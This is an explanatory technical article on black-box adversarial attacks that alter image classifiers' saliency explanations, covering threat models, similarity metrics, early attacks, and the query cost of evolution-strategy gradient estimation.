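# Black-box adversarial attacks on saliency explanations: query cost and the difficulty of attacking Grad-CAM and LIME

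## What is a saliency explanation, and what does a black-box attacker see?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as 0.91 for "dog" and 0.04 for "cat". The scores don't show what in the picture produced them. A saliency explanation is an array of numbers laid over the image, in which each number estimates how much one location contributed to the classifier's decision. This array is called the explanation map, and it can be drawn as a heat map. A radiologist can use it to check whether a network that flagged a scan was relying on the lung or on the hospital's stamp in the corner.

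Explanation maps can be fragile. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made a barely noticeable change to a photograph of a dog. The network's scores barely changed, but the explanation map now looked like the map for a photograph of a cat. They had the network's weights, so they could calculate which way to push each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights and can only submit images, look at the results and try again. The main burden is the number of submissions this takes.

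### From classifier to map

We write $f$ for the classifier and $g$ for the explanation method. For an image $x$, $f(x)$ is the list of class scores, and the predicted class $k$ is the one with the highest score, $f_k(x)$. The explanation map for that class is $g(x)$. Strictly, $g$ also depends on $f$, since a different classifier would produce a different map for the same image.

The simplest map is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a classifier whose score is just a weighted sum of pixel values. There the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but close to one particular image a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the class score. A colour pixel has three of them, one per channel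 $c$, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in magnitude:

$$g(x)_{ij} = \max_c \left| \frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial x_{ijc}} \right|$$

Computing this takes one backward pass through the network, so it is very cheap.

Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value:

$$g(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial x}$$

where $\odot$ means element by element. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, read the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the pixel went to zero. The two maps can rank pixels differently. Take a score of $3x_1 + 0.5x_2$ at $x_1 = 0.1$, $x_2 = 0.9$. The gradients are 3 and 0.5, so the first pixel looks six times as important, but the products are 0.3 and 0.45 and the second pixel wins.

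Both methods give an input a score of zero when its gradient is zero, even if the input affects the output. Shrikumar and colleagues give a toy network whose output is 0.5 when its two inputs are 0, and 0.1 when both are −1. At the second point an internal unit is inactive, so both gradients are zero, although the inputs account for the drop of 0.4.

Several other pixel-level methods, which also compute a separate score for every pixel, change the recipe:

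- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image (often a black one) to $x$, then multiplies by the difference between the two.
- Guided backpropagation sets negative components to zero as the gradient travels back through the network's non-linear units.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and works backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their weighted activations.
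- DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and shares out the difference, so in the toy network it assigns a third of the drop to one input and two thirds to the other. The revised version, in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), can also treat positive and negative contributions separately.

These are not independent targets for an attacker. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that the basic form of LRP reduces to gradient × input when all the activations are piecewise linear and the bias terms enter the calculation. (The proof does not cover every variant. Dombrowski and colleagues attacked one that keeps only positive weights in all layers but the first.)

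Coarse methods score regions instead of pixels. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer of the network to score the cells of a small grid, then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. LIME cuts the image into superpixels, which are connected groups of similar pixels, and estimates a score for each by switching them on and off. *SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used LIME with about 40 superpixels per image, which gives only about 40 scores. According to *An Evolutionary Algorithm for Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Explainable Methods* (Williams, Schrouff and Goetz, 2025), both methods are hard to attack with black-box attacks that perturb individual pixels.

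### What the attacker is searching for

A prediction-preserving attack changes the map and keeps the predicted class. In the form that Huang and colleagues use, it is a constrained search over perturbed images $x'$:

$$\max_{x'} \; D\big(g(x), g(x')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\| \le r \quad \text{and} \quad \arg\max_i f_i(x') = k$$

$D$ measures how different two maps are. The radius $r$ limits how far the new image can be from the old one. Huang and colleagues set it at 0.03 for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel pictures in ten classes, and at 0.05 for the face photographs of CelebA. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the limit applies to each pixel separately, 0.03 means no pixel changes by more than 3% of its range.

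To check the class, the attack subtracts the original class's score from the highest score among the other classes. A negative result means the prediction is unchanged, and a result rising towards zero means it is close to changing.

Keeping the top class the same is a fairly weak requirement. A perturbation that cut the network's confidence from 0.95 to 0.55 would meet it, though an alert user might well notice the drop. Dombrowski and colleagues require the whole list of class probabilities to stay approximately the same. An explanation-preserving attack does the reverse. It changes the predicted class but not the map, so a wrong answer comes with a reassuring explanation.

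The formula above rewards any change of map at all. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, pursue an aim of this kind with nothing but predictions and explanations to go on: they try to maximise the total absolute difference between the old map and the new one. A targeted map attack is more ambitious, because it tries to reproduce one chosen map, typically the map of some other image $x_t$. Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, whose black-box attack is called AttaXAI, minimise

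$$\alpha \, \|g(x') - g(x_t)\| + \beta \, \|f(x') - f(x)\|$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much a mismatch in the map counts against a drift in the scores. They also want $x'$ to stay close to $x$, though this formula has no term for it.

An untargeted attack succeeds when the new map is unlike the original, and a targeted map attack succeeds when the new map is like a given target. A map with a thousand cells can differ from the original in countless ways but match the target in only one, so success at an untargeted attack is poor evidence of success at a targeted one. A similarity of 0.3 would be a good result for an untargeted attack, where it is measured against the original, and a bad one for a targeted attack, where it is measured against the target.

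### What one query returns

A query is one submission of an image $x'$, for which the attacker receives only the class scores $f(x')$ and the explanation map $g(x')$. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. (Their abstract refers to logits, the raw scores before conversion to probabilities, and their main text to the probability vector, but the difference is minor here.) They call the assumption realistic because explanation tools are now part of real applications, and they cite three surveys, all on medicine. This is better evidence that such tools are in use than that an outsider could submit thousands of images to one and receive numerical maps.

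This attacker knows more than the usual black-box attacker on a classifier, who submits an input and observes only the predicted class probabilities (Williams and Li, 2022, *Art-Attack*). A "hard-label" attacker sees only the name of the winning class. That is enough to fool a classifier, but someone trying to change an explanation could confirm only that the class had stayed the same, without seeing how the map had changed. An attacker with scores but no map is somewhere in between. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (2024) describes a way to produce gradient-type maps in a black-box setting, so such an attacker could try to reconstruct the map, though this would presumably take many extra queries per map.

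A white-box attacker has the weights and can differentiate anything computed from them, including the saliency map. But differentiating a gradient map requires the network's second derivative, which is zero almost everywhere in networks built from ReLUs (units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged). Dombrowski and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the ReLU with a smooth approximation during the search, then testing the finished image on the original network.

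"Black-box" describes what the attacker can see. The service itself may compute gradients on every query, and most of the methods above require it to. If it returns an input-gradient map, the attacker sees the size of the largest derivative at each pixel, but not its sign or the derivatives for the other two colour channels. These values describe how the class score responds to changes in the pixels. The attacker needs to know how the *map* responds to those changes, which no single reply shows, so they have to compare the replies to many slightly different images.

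Queries also differ in how much computation they require. A single LIME map needs many model evaluations, each of which is one forward pass of the classifier. Huang and colleagues timed the map comparisons for batches of 1,000 CelebA images on one graphics processor. A batch took 0.06 seconds with gradient × input and about 740 seconds with LIME, although both count as the same number of queries.

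### Measuring how far a map has moved

Three measures are common. For maps $a$ and $b$ with $n$ cells each, the mean squared error is

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2$$

and is zero for identical maps. The Pearson correlation is

$$\text{PCC} = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the averages. It is 1 when the maps are the same up to scale and offset, 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 when one map is the other turned upside down. The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from image processing. It compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows, and is 1 for identical images. Researchers also apply it to the pictures themselves, to check that the perturbation is hard to see.

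The measures can give different results for which of two altered maps has changed more. For example, an original map might have four cells with values 0.22, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.28, which sum to one, and two altered versions that also sum to one.

| Altered map | MSE | PCC |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed: 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 | 0.002 | −1 |
| Sharpened: 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.008 | 1 |

The MSE between the reversed map and the original is a quarter of the sharpened map's, although the reversed map ranks the cells in exactly the opposite order. The sharpened map has a PCC of 1 with the original, the same as an unchanged map would. SSIM, computed with the four cells as one window and a value range of 1, is about −0.05 for the reversed map and 0.42 for the sharpened one. Like PCC, SSIM is higher for the sharpened map, but sharpening still lowers it below 1.

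Another weakness of MSE is that it depends on image size. Dombrowski and colleagues scale every map to sum to one. Over 224 × 224 pixels, a usual input size for networks trained on the photo collection ImageNet, the average cell is about 0.00002, and its square is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Over 32 × 32 pixels, the same square is about 10⁻⁶. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues report final map errors of 6 to 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ on ImageNet and roughly 10⁻⁶ on the small pictures of CIFAR-100. If they scaled their maps in the same way, image size alone could explain that gap, and an error of 10⁻¹⁰ is much less impressive than it sounds. They also observed that a smaller distance to the target map did not always make an attack more convincing.

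Huang and colleagues compared the three measures by eye on a few images and judged that PCC tracked the visible difference between maps best and SSIM worst. They treat the old and new maps as inconsistent if their PCC is below 0.4, consistent if it is above 0.6, and undecided in between. They take these thresholds from a general guide to correlation coefficients and call them a rule of thumb that may vary with the application. Their appendix uses different bands, with 0 to 0.3 as weak association and 0.5 to 1 as strong, so a PCC of 0.55 is undecided under the first scheme but strong under the second.

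Unusually, their search maximises 1/PCC, which grows without limit as the correlation falls towards zero from above. A perfectly inverted map would score −1 (or 1, ignoring the sign), no better than an unchanged one. The search therefore favours maps unrelated to the original over inverted ones.

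## Why attack the explanation rather than the prediction?

Suppose a network correctly reports a malignant tumour in a CT scan, and a radiologist uses the explanation map to decide where to take a biopsy. In a prediction-preserving attack, someone has altered the scan so that the network still reports a malignant tumour but the map highlights healthy tissue. The radiologist then takes the biopsy from the wrong place, and the sample may show no cancer. *A View on Vulnerabilites* (Pachl, Langer and colleagues), a survey of more than 70 publications up to March 2024, describes a case of this kind.

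An explanation-preserving attack can make the network wrongly classify a tumour as benign while the saliency map still highlights it. A reviewer who checks whether the network used the right part of the scan finds nothing wrong. This is possible because a saliency map shows which part of an image affected the score, but not how. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) lists this among the known limits of such maps.

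The reviewer can also be a program. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues cite several defences and detectors that use explanation maps to catch adversarial images. They also cite evidence that fooling a classifier can disturb the map. An attacker who keeps the map unchanged removes that clue. Zhang and colleagues fooled classifier and map together with white-box attacks in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) describes a similar attack on classifiers of time series, such as heart recordings. The attack made the classifier output a class the attacker chose, while keeping the explanation close to the one for the original class. It was meant to test auditors' assumption that a stable and plausible explanation means a trustworthy decision.

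### The first demonstration

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017; published at AAAI in 2019) contains the earliest attack on explanations that Baniecki and Biecek (2023) could identify in their survey, *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*. The attack preserved the model's prediction while targeting three pixel-level explanation methods: the input gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Ghorbani and colleagues ran it on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, using a small network called SqueezeNet, and on CIFAR-10, using a network of their own.

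They limited the change to each pixel value to at most 8, which is about 3% if values run from 0 to 255. The attack takes 300 small steps. At each one it moves every pixel value up or down by 0.5, in whichever direction increases a measure $D$ of how much the map has changed:

$$x^{p} = x^{p-1} + 0.5 \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x D(x, x^{p-1})\big)$$

At the end it keeps the image with the largest $D$ among those that still have the original class. They tried three versions of $D$, with every map scaled to sum to one:

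- The top-k attack lowers the total score of the $k$ pixels that were most important in the original map.
- The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, on the theory that this is where a viewer looks.
- The region attack raises the total score inside an area that the attacker picks.

The region attack altered a photograph of a trailer truck so that the focus of its saliency map moved to a cloud above the truck. The network still classified the picture as a trailer truck. A region attack is easier than a targeted map attack because the map outside the chosen region can look like anything.

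Ghorbani and colleagues measured the damage by rank correlation (whether the pixels keep their order of importance) and by how many of the 1,000 most important pixels stay in the top 1,000. For comparison, they shifted each pixel up or down by 8 at random, which alone reduced this overlap to less than 30% on average for all three methods. They plot the average results of the top-k and mass-centre attacks without printing the values, but describe both attacks as far more effective than random noise. The predicted class never changed, and the network's confidence didn't change significantly.

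The result for random noise is less alarming than it sounds, even though random noise needs no search. The top 1,000 pixels are only 2% of a 224 × 224 image, so a map can look much the same even when near neighbours replace most of them. Ghorbani and colleagues report in an appendix that random noise disturbed small patches of the map but left its overall shape largely intact. The movement of the map's centre of mass was the measure that best matched what people would see.

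Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack. CIFAR-10 images were more robust than ImageNet ones, which fits Ghorbani and colleagues' view that more pixels make a map more fragile. They also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training images that mattered most to it. With a perturbation of 8, an average of only two of the top five training images stayed there.

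All of these attacks used the network's weights, so they show that the perturbations exist but give little evidence of whether an attacker without the weights could find them.

### Who would gain?

A fraudster might use an explanation-preserving attack, which changes the prediction, to make a payment pass as legitimate. The normal-looking explanation helps get the payment past the person who checks it. The motive for a prediction-preserving attack is less obvious, since it changes only the explanation and the system still gives the same answer.

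Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, suggest several reasons to attack the explanation rather than the prediction. A bank's model might rightly reject a loan, but an altered explanation could lead the applicant to fix the wrong problem. The altered explanation might also show race or religion as the reason for the rejection, making a sound model look discriminatory. Or it might hide a real bias behind acceptable reasons. These scenarios are hypothetical, as Vadillo and colleagues didn't test the attacks on people.

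The likely attacker depends partly on who controls the input. The loan applicant controls it, at least in part, but has little reason to want a misleading account of their own rejection. A company that wants to hide its model's bias controls what it submits to an auditor, but it usually has the weights too, so it doesn't need a black-box attack and could even alter the model. Query access would matter if the company rented the model from someone else. A rival who wants to embarrass the company is a more plausible black-box attacker, because they can submit their own images through an ordinary account and a few absurd maps would be enough for a damaging article.

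The biopsy case requires an attacker who can tamper with a patient's scans. That attacker could presumably do as much harm by changing the diagnosis, but Ghorbani and colleagues point out that an attack might be especially hard to detect when the label hasn't changed. The attacker would still need a way to query the hospital's system many times before inserting the altered scan.

Pachl and colleagues are also cautious about whether outsiders could attack explanations, because most published attacks assume knowledge of the model's architecture, its weights and the explanation method. Developers and malicious insiders are therefore best placed to carry them out. Pachl and colleagues consider it more feasible to attack the prediction, using explanations as a guide. Some of these attacks already need only queries, including one that uses a genetic algorithm and keeps the explanation similar to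 the original.

Which attacks work also depends on the user. In Vadillo and colleagues' analysis, any of these attacks can work on someone with no expertise. An expert will notice a wrong class, so the attacker needs an ambiguous image, such as a photograph of two objects in which the network predicts the less prominent one and the map highlights it. In a self-driving car, nobody has time to look at a map, so an attacker can ignore the map.

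Every black-box version also depends on the system returning a map, and there seems to be no published count of deployed products that do. Radiology is the obvious place to look, since it accounts for 77% of the AI-enabled medical devices that the US regulator has cleared, according to *Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI*, but that figure includes devices whether or not they show a map. *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* examined saliency maps under subtle perturbations on more than 190,000 chest X-rays. One of the systems it tested came from a commercial vendor, but it was a research prototype.

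### Attacks as tests

The other reason to build these attacks is to evaluate explanation methods, which is useful even if no one has a motive to attack them. Scanner noise or a change of camera settings can also perturb an image. Someone choosing between gradient maps, Grad-CAM and LIME would want to know how much each map can change when the image hardly does. Williams and colleagues present the vulnerability of existing methods as a reason for more robust evaluation.

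White-box attacks are awkward for comparing explanation methods. To follow a gradient towards a different map, the tester has to differentiate every step that produces the map. This works for an input-gradient map once a smooth function replaces the ReLUs. It doesn't work for LIME, which cuts the image into superpixels before it scores anything. A small change to a pixel either leaves the superpixel borders where they were or shifts them abruptly, so that step has no useful derivative. The tester could invent a workaround, but if LIME then came out as more robust, the reason might be either LIME itself or a weak workaround.

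A black-box attack avoids this. The tester can run the same search, with the same perturbation limit and number of queries, against any method that produces a map, and SAFARI relies on this. The tester may well have the weights and not use them. The need for queries also limits a tester less than an intruder, because tens of thousands of queries take computing time but won't get the tester's account blocked.

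The same search can be a harder test for some explanation methods than for others. A search that adjusts individual pixels may work well against a map with a score for every pixel but fail against one with 40 scores. Finding a damaging perturbation shows that the method is fragile at that image, but finding none doesn't show that it is robust, because the search may have been bad.

### Do altered maps mislead people?

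No published experiment seems to have compared the decisions of one group shown the original map with those of another group shown an adversarially altered map and the same prediction. The radiology study of chest X-rays covers a similar subject and included a reading test with 270 pairs of images, but its two radiologists are too few to establish how altered maps affect clinical decisions in general.

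Research on unaltered saliency maps gives some reason to doubt that altered ones would do much harm. Müller reviewed 68 user studies and found that saliency maps sometimes improved people's performance, but often made no difference or made it worse. She excluded simulated explanations, so the review wouldn't include experiments with deliberately faked maps. In one trial, which *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates as having a low risk of bias, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map wasn't statistically significant. If genuine maps help so little with diagnosis, altering them may not reduce accuracy much. Altered maps could matter more in choosing a biopsy site, because the doctor wants to know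 the location itself.

Saliency maps do affect what people believe about a classifier, though. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) reports a study in which participants predicted an AI's answers. Saliency maps made them better at predicting its mistakes but worse at predicting its correct answers. The maps seem to have made people expect errors in general, so a rival might be able to use them to undermine trust in a good classifier.

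The largest relevant experiment is a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues. For patients with acute respiratory failure, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone, according to The Hospitalist. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that accuracy rose by 4.4% when clinicians saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3% when the predictions came from a deliberately biased model. Adding explanations to the biased predictions did not reverse this fall. Some of the explanations plainly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

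That study did not test attacks on maps, but its results bear on both kinds of attack. Clinicians who don't take a strange map as a warning might also accept one that points at the wrong tissue, which could misdirect a biopsy. For the same reason, an attacker who wants a wrong diagnosis to be accepted may not need to preserve the map. Explanation-preserving attacks make most sense against a program that compares maps, or against a reviewer who gives maps more weight than these clinicians did.

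### Does the law require explanations?

Vitrack Tamam and colleagues say that the law sometimes requires interpretability, but they don't name a law. Pachl and colleagues cite the EU AI Act, particularly Article 13, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it properly. The article doesn't prescribe saliency maps or any other explanation method. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them, in areas such as credit and hiring. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the decision and the main reasons for it, which a company could presumably give in a letter without a saliency map.

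*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 13 is among those duties, so it doesn't apply yet. It is therefore too strong to call saliency maps "legally required" under the Act, now or later. A company might still choose to use them to help it comply, and then their reliability would matter. Article 15 may be more relevant to attackers, because it requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs, though whether an explanation map counts as an output is debatable.

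### Is the altered map wrong?

The map may have changed because the network's computation changed. For example, a toy classifier might score an image by the larger of its two pixel values, $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$. For the image (0.51, 0.50), the score is 0.51 and the gradient map is (1, 0), which assigns all the importance to the first pixel. For the image (0.50, 0.51), the score is the same but the map is (0, 1). Each map correctly gives the derivatives at its own image, even though the two images are nearly identical.

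Ghorbani and colleagues raise this objection to their own work. They say their attack reveals fragility in the network rather than a fault in the explanation methods, which correctly report the network's sensitivity at each of the two images.

I think of a radiologist's position here as the natural reply: the tumour hasn't moved.

 

Two scans that look alike and have the same diagnosis should lead to the same biopsy site. But a tiny amount of noise can change which area a saliency map highlights, and a radiologist who sees only one of the scans can't know that the noise would have moved it. The map may accurately describe how the network treats those exact pixel values and still be useless for choosing a biopsy site.

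The toy classifier's gradient maps are correct as derivatives, but they don't show everything the score depends on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. For the input (0.51, 0.50), setting the first pixel to zero lowers the score only to 0.50, because the second pixel then determines it. Setting both to zero lowers it to 0. The two pixels together determine the score, but each gradient map leaves one of them out.

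The objection has more force for a developer who is debugging the network. Opposite maps for two nearly identical images correctly show that the network is unstable there, and a steadier map might hide this. The objection also affects where to look for a remedy. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest changing the network and its inputs, such as by rounding pixel values to a few discrete levels or training the network to be closer to linear.

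## Why does an evolution-strategy attack on pixels need tens of thousands of queries?

Ghorbani et al. and Dombrowski et al. could use the network's weights to calculate, at every step, whether to raise or lower each pixel value. An attacker without the weights has to estimate this from the system's outputs. A 224 × 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values, and a few dozen queries give only a very rough estimate of how to change them all. AttaXAI, the attack by Vitrack Tamam et al., makes a series of these rough estimates, using up to 50,000 queries per image.

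An attacker could instead test the values one at a time, raising each one slightly, then lowering it, and using the difference between the two results to get the slope. According to *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018), each step then takes $2d$ queries for an input with $d$ values, which is 301,056 here. Dombrowski and colleagues used 1,500 steps for most explanation methods, so copying their attack this way would take about 450 million queries. *Prior Convictions* (2018) reports that this basic approach fooled classifiers but required a prohibitive number of queries.

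### Estimating a gradient from random noise

A natural evolution strategy (NES) changes all the pixel values at once. The attacker defines a loss, a number that gets smaller as the attack gets closer to its goal. They make many copies of the current image, add different random noise to each, and use the losses of these copies to estimate the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Then they move the image in the opposite direction.

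We write $\hat x$ for the current image and $L$ for the loss. Each noisy copy is $z = \hat x + \sigma u$, where $u$ contains $d$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. NES works with the average loss of these copies:

$$J(\hat x) = \mathbb{E}[L(z)] = \int L(z)\, \pi(z \mid \hat x)\, dz$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability density of $z$. Moving $\hat x$ changes which copies are likely, but it doesn't change the loss of any particular copy, so only $\pi$ has to be differentiated. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$,

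$$\nabla J(\hat x) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(z)\, \nabla_{\hat x} \log \pi(z \mid \hat x)\big]$$

For Gaussian noise, $\log \pi$ is a constant minus $\|z - \hat x\|^2 / 2\sigma^2$. Its gradient is $(z - \hat x)/\sigma^2$, which equals $u/\sigma$. Averaging over $n$ copies gives the estimate:

$$\widehat{\nabla J} = \frac{1}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\hat x + \sigma u_i)\, u_i$$

The attacker uses the replies to its queries to calculate a weighted sum of the noise samples. Noise that raised the loss gets more weight than noise that lowered it, so the sum tends to point in a direction that increases the loss.

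The sum leans only slightly toward the gradient, though. Suppose the current loss is 100 and the noise typically changes it by 0.1. All the weights are then close to 100, so the sum is mostly random noise unrelated to the gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used NES to fool classifiers and submitted the noisy copies in pairs, $\hat x + \sigma u$ and $\hat x - \sigma u$. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels the 100 and leaves the part that depends on the direction of the noise.

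Averaging over noisy copies also helps with the ReLU problem that led Dombrowski and colleagues to smooth their network. The gradient of a raw class score is constant within small regions of image space and jumps at their borders, so an attack has no slope to follow inside a region. The noise in NES smooths out these jumps if it is strong enough to move some copies into another region.

A loss with a single input $x$ shows why the noise strength $\sigma$ matters. Let the loss be 1 when $x$ is negative and 0 otherwise, and let the attacker start at $x = -0.5$, where the slope is zero. With $\sigma = 1$, the average loss over noisy copies of $x$ has a slope of −0.35, so the attacker can see that increasing $x$ lowers the loss. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the slope is only about −0.000015, because almost no copies cross zero.

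### AttaXAI step by step

To Vitrack Tamam and colleagues' knowledge, AttaXAI was the first black-box attack on gradient-based explanations of image classifiers. It is a targeted map attack, so the attacker first needs a target map, which they can get by submitting some other image $x_t$. Starting from the original image $x$, they then repeat these steps:

1. Make a population of noisy copies of the current image $\hat x$.
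2. Submit each copy, and record its class scores and its explanation map for the original class.
3. Calculate each copy's loss.
4. Estimate the gradient of the average loss with respect to $\hat x$. Do the same for the noise strength $\sigma$.
5. Adjust $\hat x$ and $\sigma$, then reduce the learning rate by 0.1%.

The loss is the two-term formula given earlier, except that the pseudocode squares both distances:

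$$L(z) = \alpha \, \|g(z) - g(x_t)\|^2 + \beta \, \|f(z) - f(x)\|^2$$

On ImageNet, the map term has a weight of $\alpha = 10^{11}$ and the score term a weight of $\beta = 10^6$. The map weight is so large because the differences between maps are numerically tiny.

The printed version of the fifth step has a sign error. It adds the estimated gradient to the image, which would make the loss larger, although the stated aim is to minimise it. The descent form is

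$$\hat x \leftarrow \hat x - \eta \, \widehat{\nabla J}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The update for $\sigma$ needs the same correction. The mistake is probably only in the write-up, since the reported losses do fall.

The pseudocode also does not limit how far $\hat x$ can move from $x$, whereas Ilyas and colleagues pull every pixel value back to within 0.05 of the original after each step. It does not pair the copies or subtract the current loss either, so running it as printed would give noisier estimates than the calculations below assume.

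Vitrack Tamam and colleagues chose an evolution strategy partly because the attacker can evaluate many copies in parallel, which saves time but not queries. They also tried Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the noise values more evenly than independent draws do, but it did not affect how much the image changed. *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* similarly reports that the choice of noise distribution was largely unimportant in attacks on classifiers.

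### How good is an estimate from 50 samples?

*Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) points out that attacks usually normalise the gradient, so only the direction of the estimate matters, not its length. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient measures the accuracy of that direction. It is 1 when the estimate points the same way as the true gradient and 0 when the two are perpendicular.

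Suppose the loss is roughly linear near the current image and the attacker has removed its constant part. Noise $u_i$ then changes the loss by $\sigma \, \nabla L \cdot u_i$, and the estimate becomes

$$\widehat{\nabla J} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\nabla L \cdot u_i)\, u_i$$

Each term has a component along the true gradient and a component at right angles to it. The components along the gradient all point the same way, and their average is about as long as the gradient itself. The remaining components point in random directions. They partly cancel, but with $d$ dimensions and $n$ samples their average still has a length of about $\|\nabla L\| \sqrt{d/n}$. By Pythagoras, the cosine is therefore

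$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + d/n}} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d}}$$

| Samples | Cosine, 224 × 224 image | Cosine, 32 × 32 image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 50,000 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

A sample here is one random direction, which costs two queries if the attacker submits copies in pairs.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) proved a similar result in *QEBA* for an attacker who sees only the predicted class. For 100 queries and an image of the same size, their result gives a cosine of about 0.02. This is slightly worse than the 0.026 from the formula above because each query reveals only which side of the boundary between two classes the image is on.

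A cosine of 0.02 isn't useless. Small steps in that direction still lower the loss, and the attacker can take many of them. To see how much they add up to, let $K$ be the largest curvature of the loss. A step of length $s$ in a direction with cosine $c$ lowers the loss by at least

$$c\, s\, \|\nabla L\| - \tfrac{1}{2} K s^2$$

The best choice of $s$ gives a decrease of $c^2 \|\nabla L\|^2 / 2K$. An exact gradient has $c = 1$, so an estimated gradient guarantees only a fraction $c^2 = n/(n+d)$ of the decrease that an exact one does.

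An attacker who uses 50,000 samples on 1,000 steps of 50 samples each makes $1{,}000 \times 50/150{,}578$, or about a third, of the progress of one exact step. Using all the samples on one step gives a quarter. The split makes little difference because either way the attacker needs at least $d$ samples to match a single exact step. This agrees with *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* (2017), cited by Ilyas and colleagues, in which Nesterov and Spokoiny showed that gradient-free methods usually need at most about $d$ times as many iterations as ordinary gradient descent on convex functions.

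Dividing the query budget differently can still affect image quality. After its first success, *AutoZOOM* (2018), a classifier attack, switches to more accurate estimates to fine-tune the image.

The white-box version of the targeted map attack took 1,500 steps, so a third of a step is far too little. This calculation must be too pessimistic if AttaXAI works at all.

### Fewer useful directions

The calculation assumes that the loss could be equally curved in all 150,528 directions. If the loss depends on only $r$ of them, errors in the other directions don't affect it, so $r$ takes the place of $d$. With $r = 1{,}000$, the same 1,000 steps of 50 samples would be worth about 48 exact steps. With $r = 100$, they would be worth 333. Errors in the other directions would still add visible noise to the picture, though, without helping to change the map.

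There is some evidence that classifiers have fewer useful directions than pixel values. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, which means that smooth patterns can capture a good part of the gradient. Li and colleagues tried three ways to restrict the search:

- They drew noise on a small grid and enlarged it smoothly to the size of the image.
- They used only low-frequency patterns, like those that image compression keeps.
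- They took the main patterns from the gradients of other networks, whose weights the attacker does have.

They report that a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions could contain half the gradient's length. A randomly chosen sixteenth would contain only a quarter, and their formula implies that searching it would be no better than searching the whole image. They say the well-chosen subspace raises the cosine for 100 queries from around 0.02 to around 0.06, although their formula gives only about 0.04. Doubling the cosine cuts the queries needed for a given accuracy to a quarter, which isn't enough to reduce tens of thousands of queries to hundreds.

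These measurements concern the gradient of a classifier's scores. AttaXAI's loss depends on how the *map* changes with the pixels, and that gradient may be less smooth. Attackers can also directly reduce how many values they adjust, as Williams and colleagues do by adding semi-transparent coloured circles instead of changing individual pixels.

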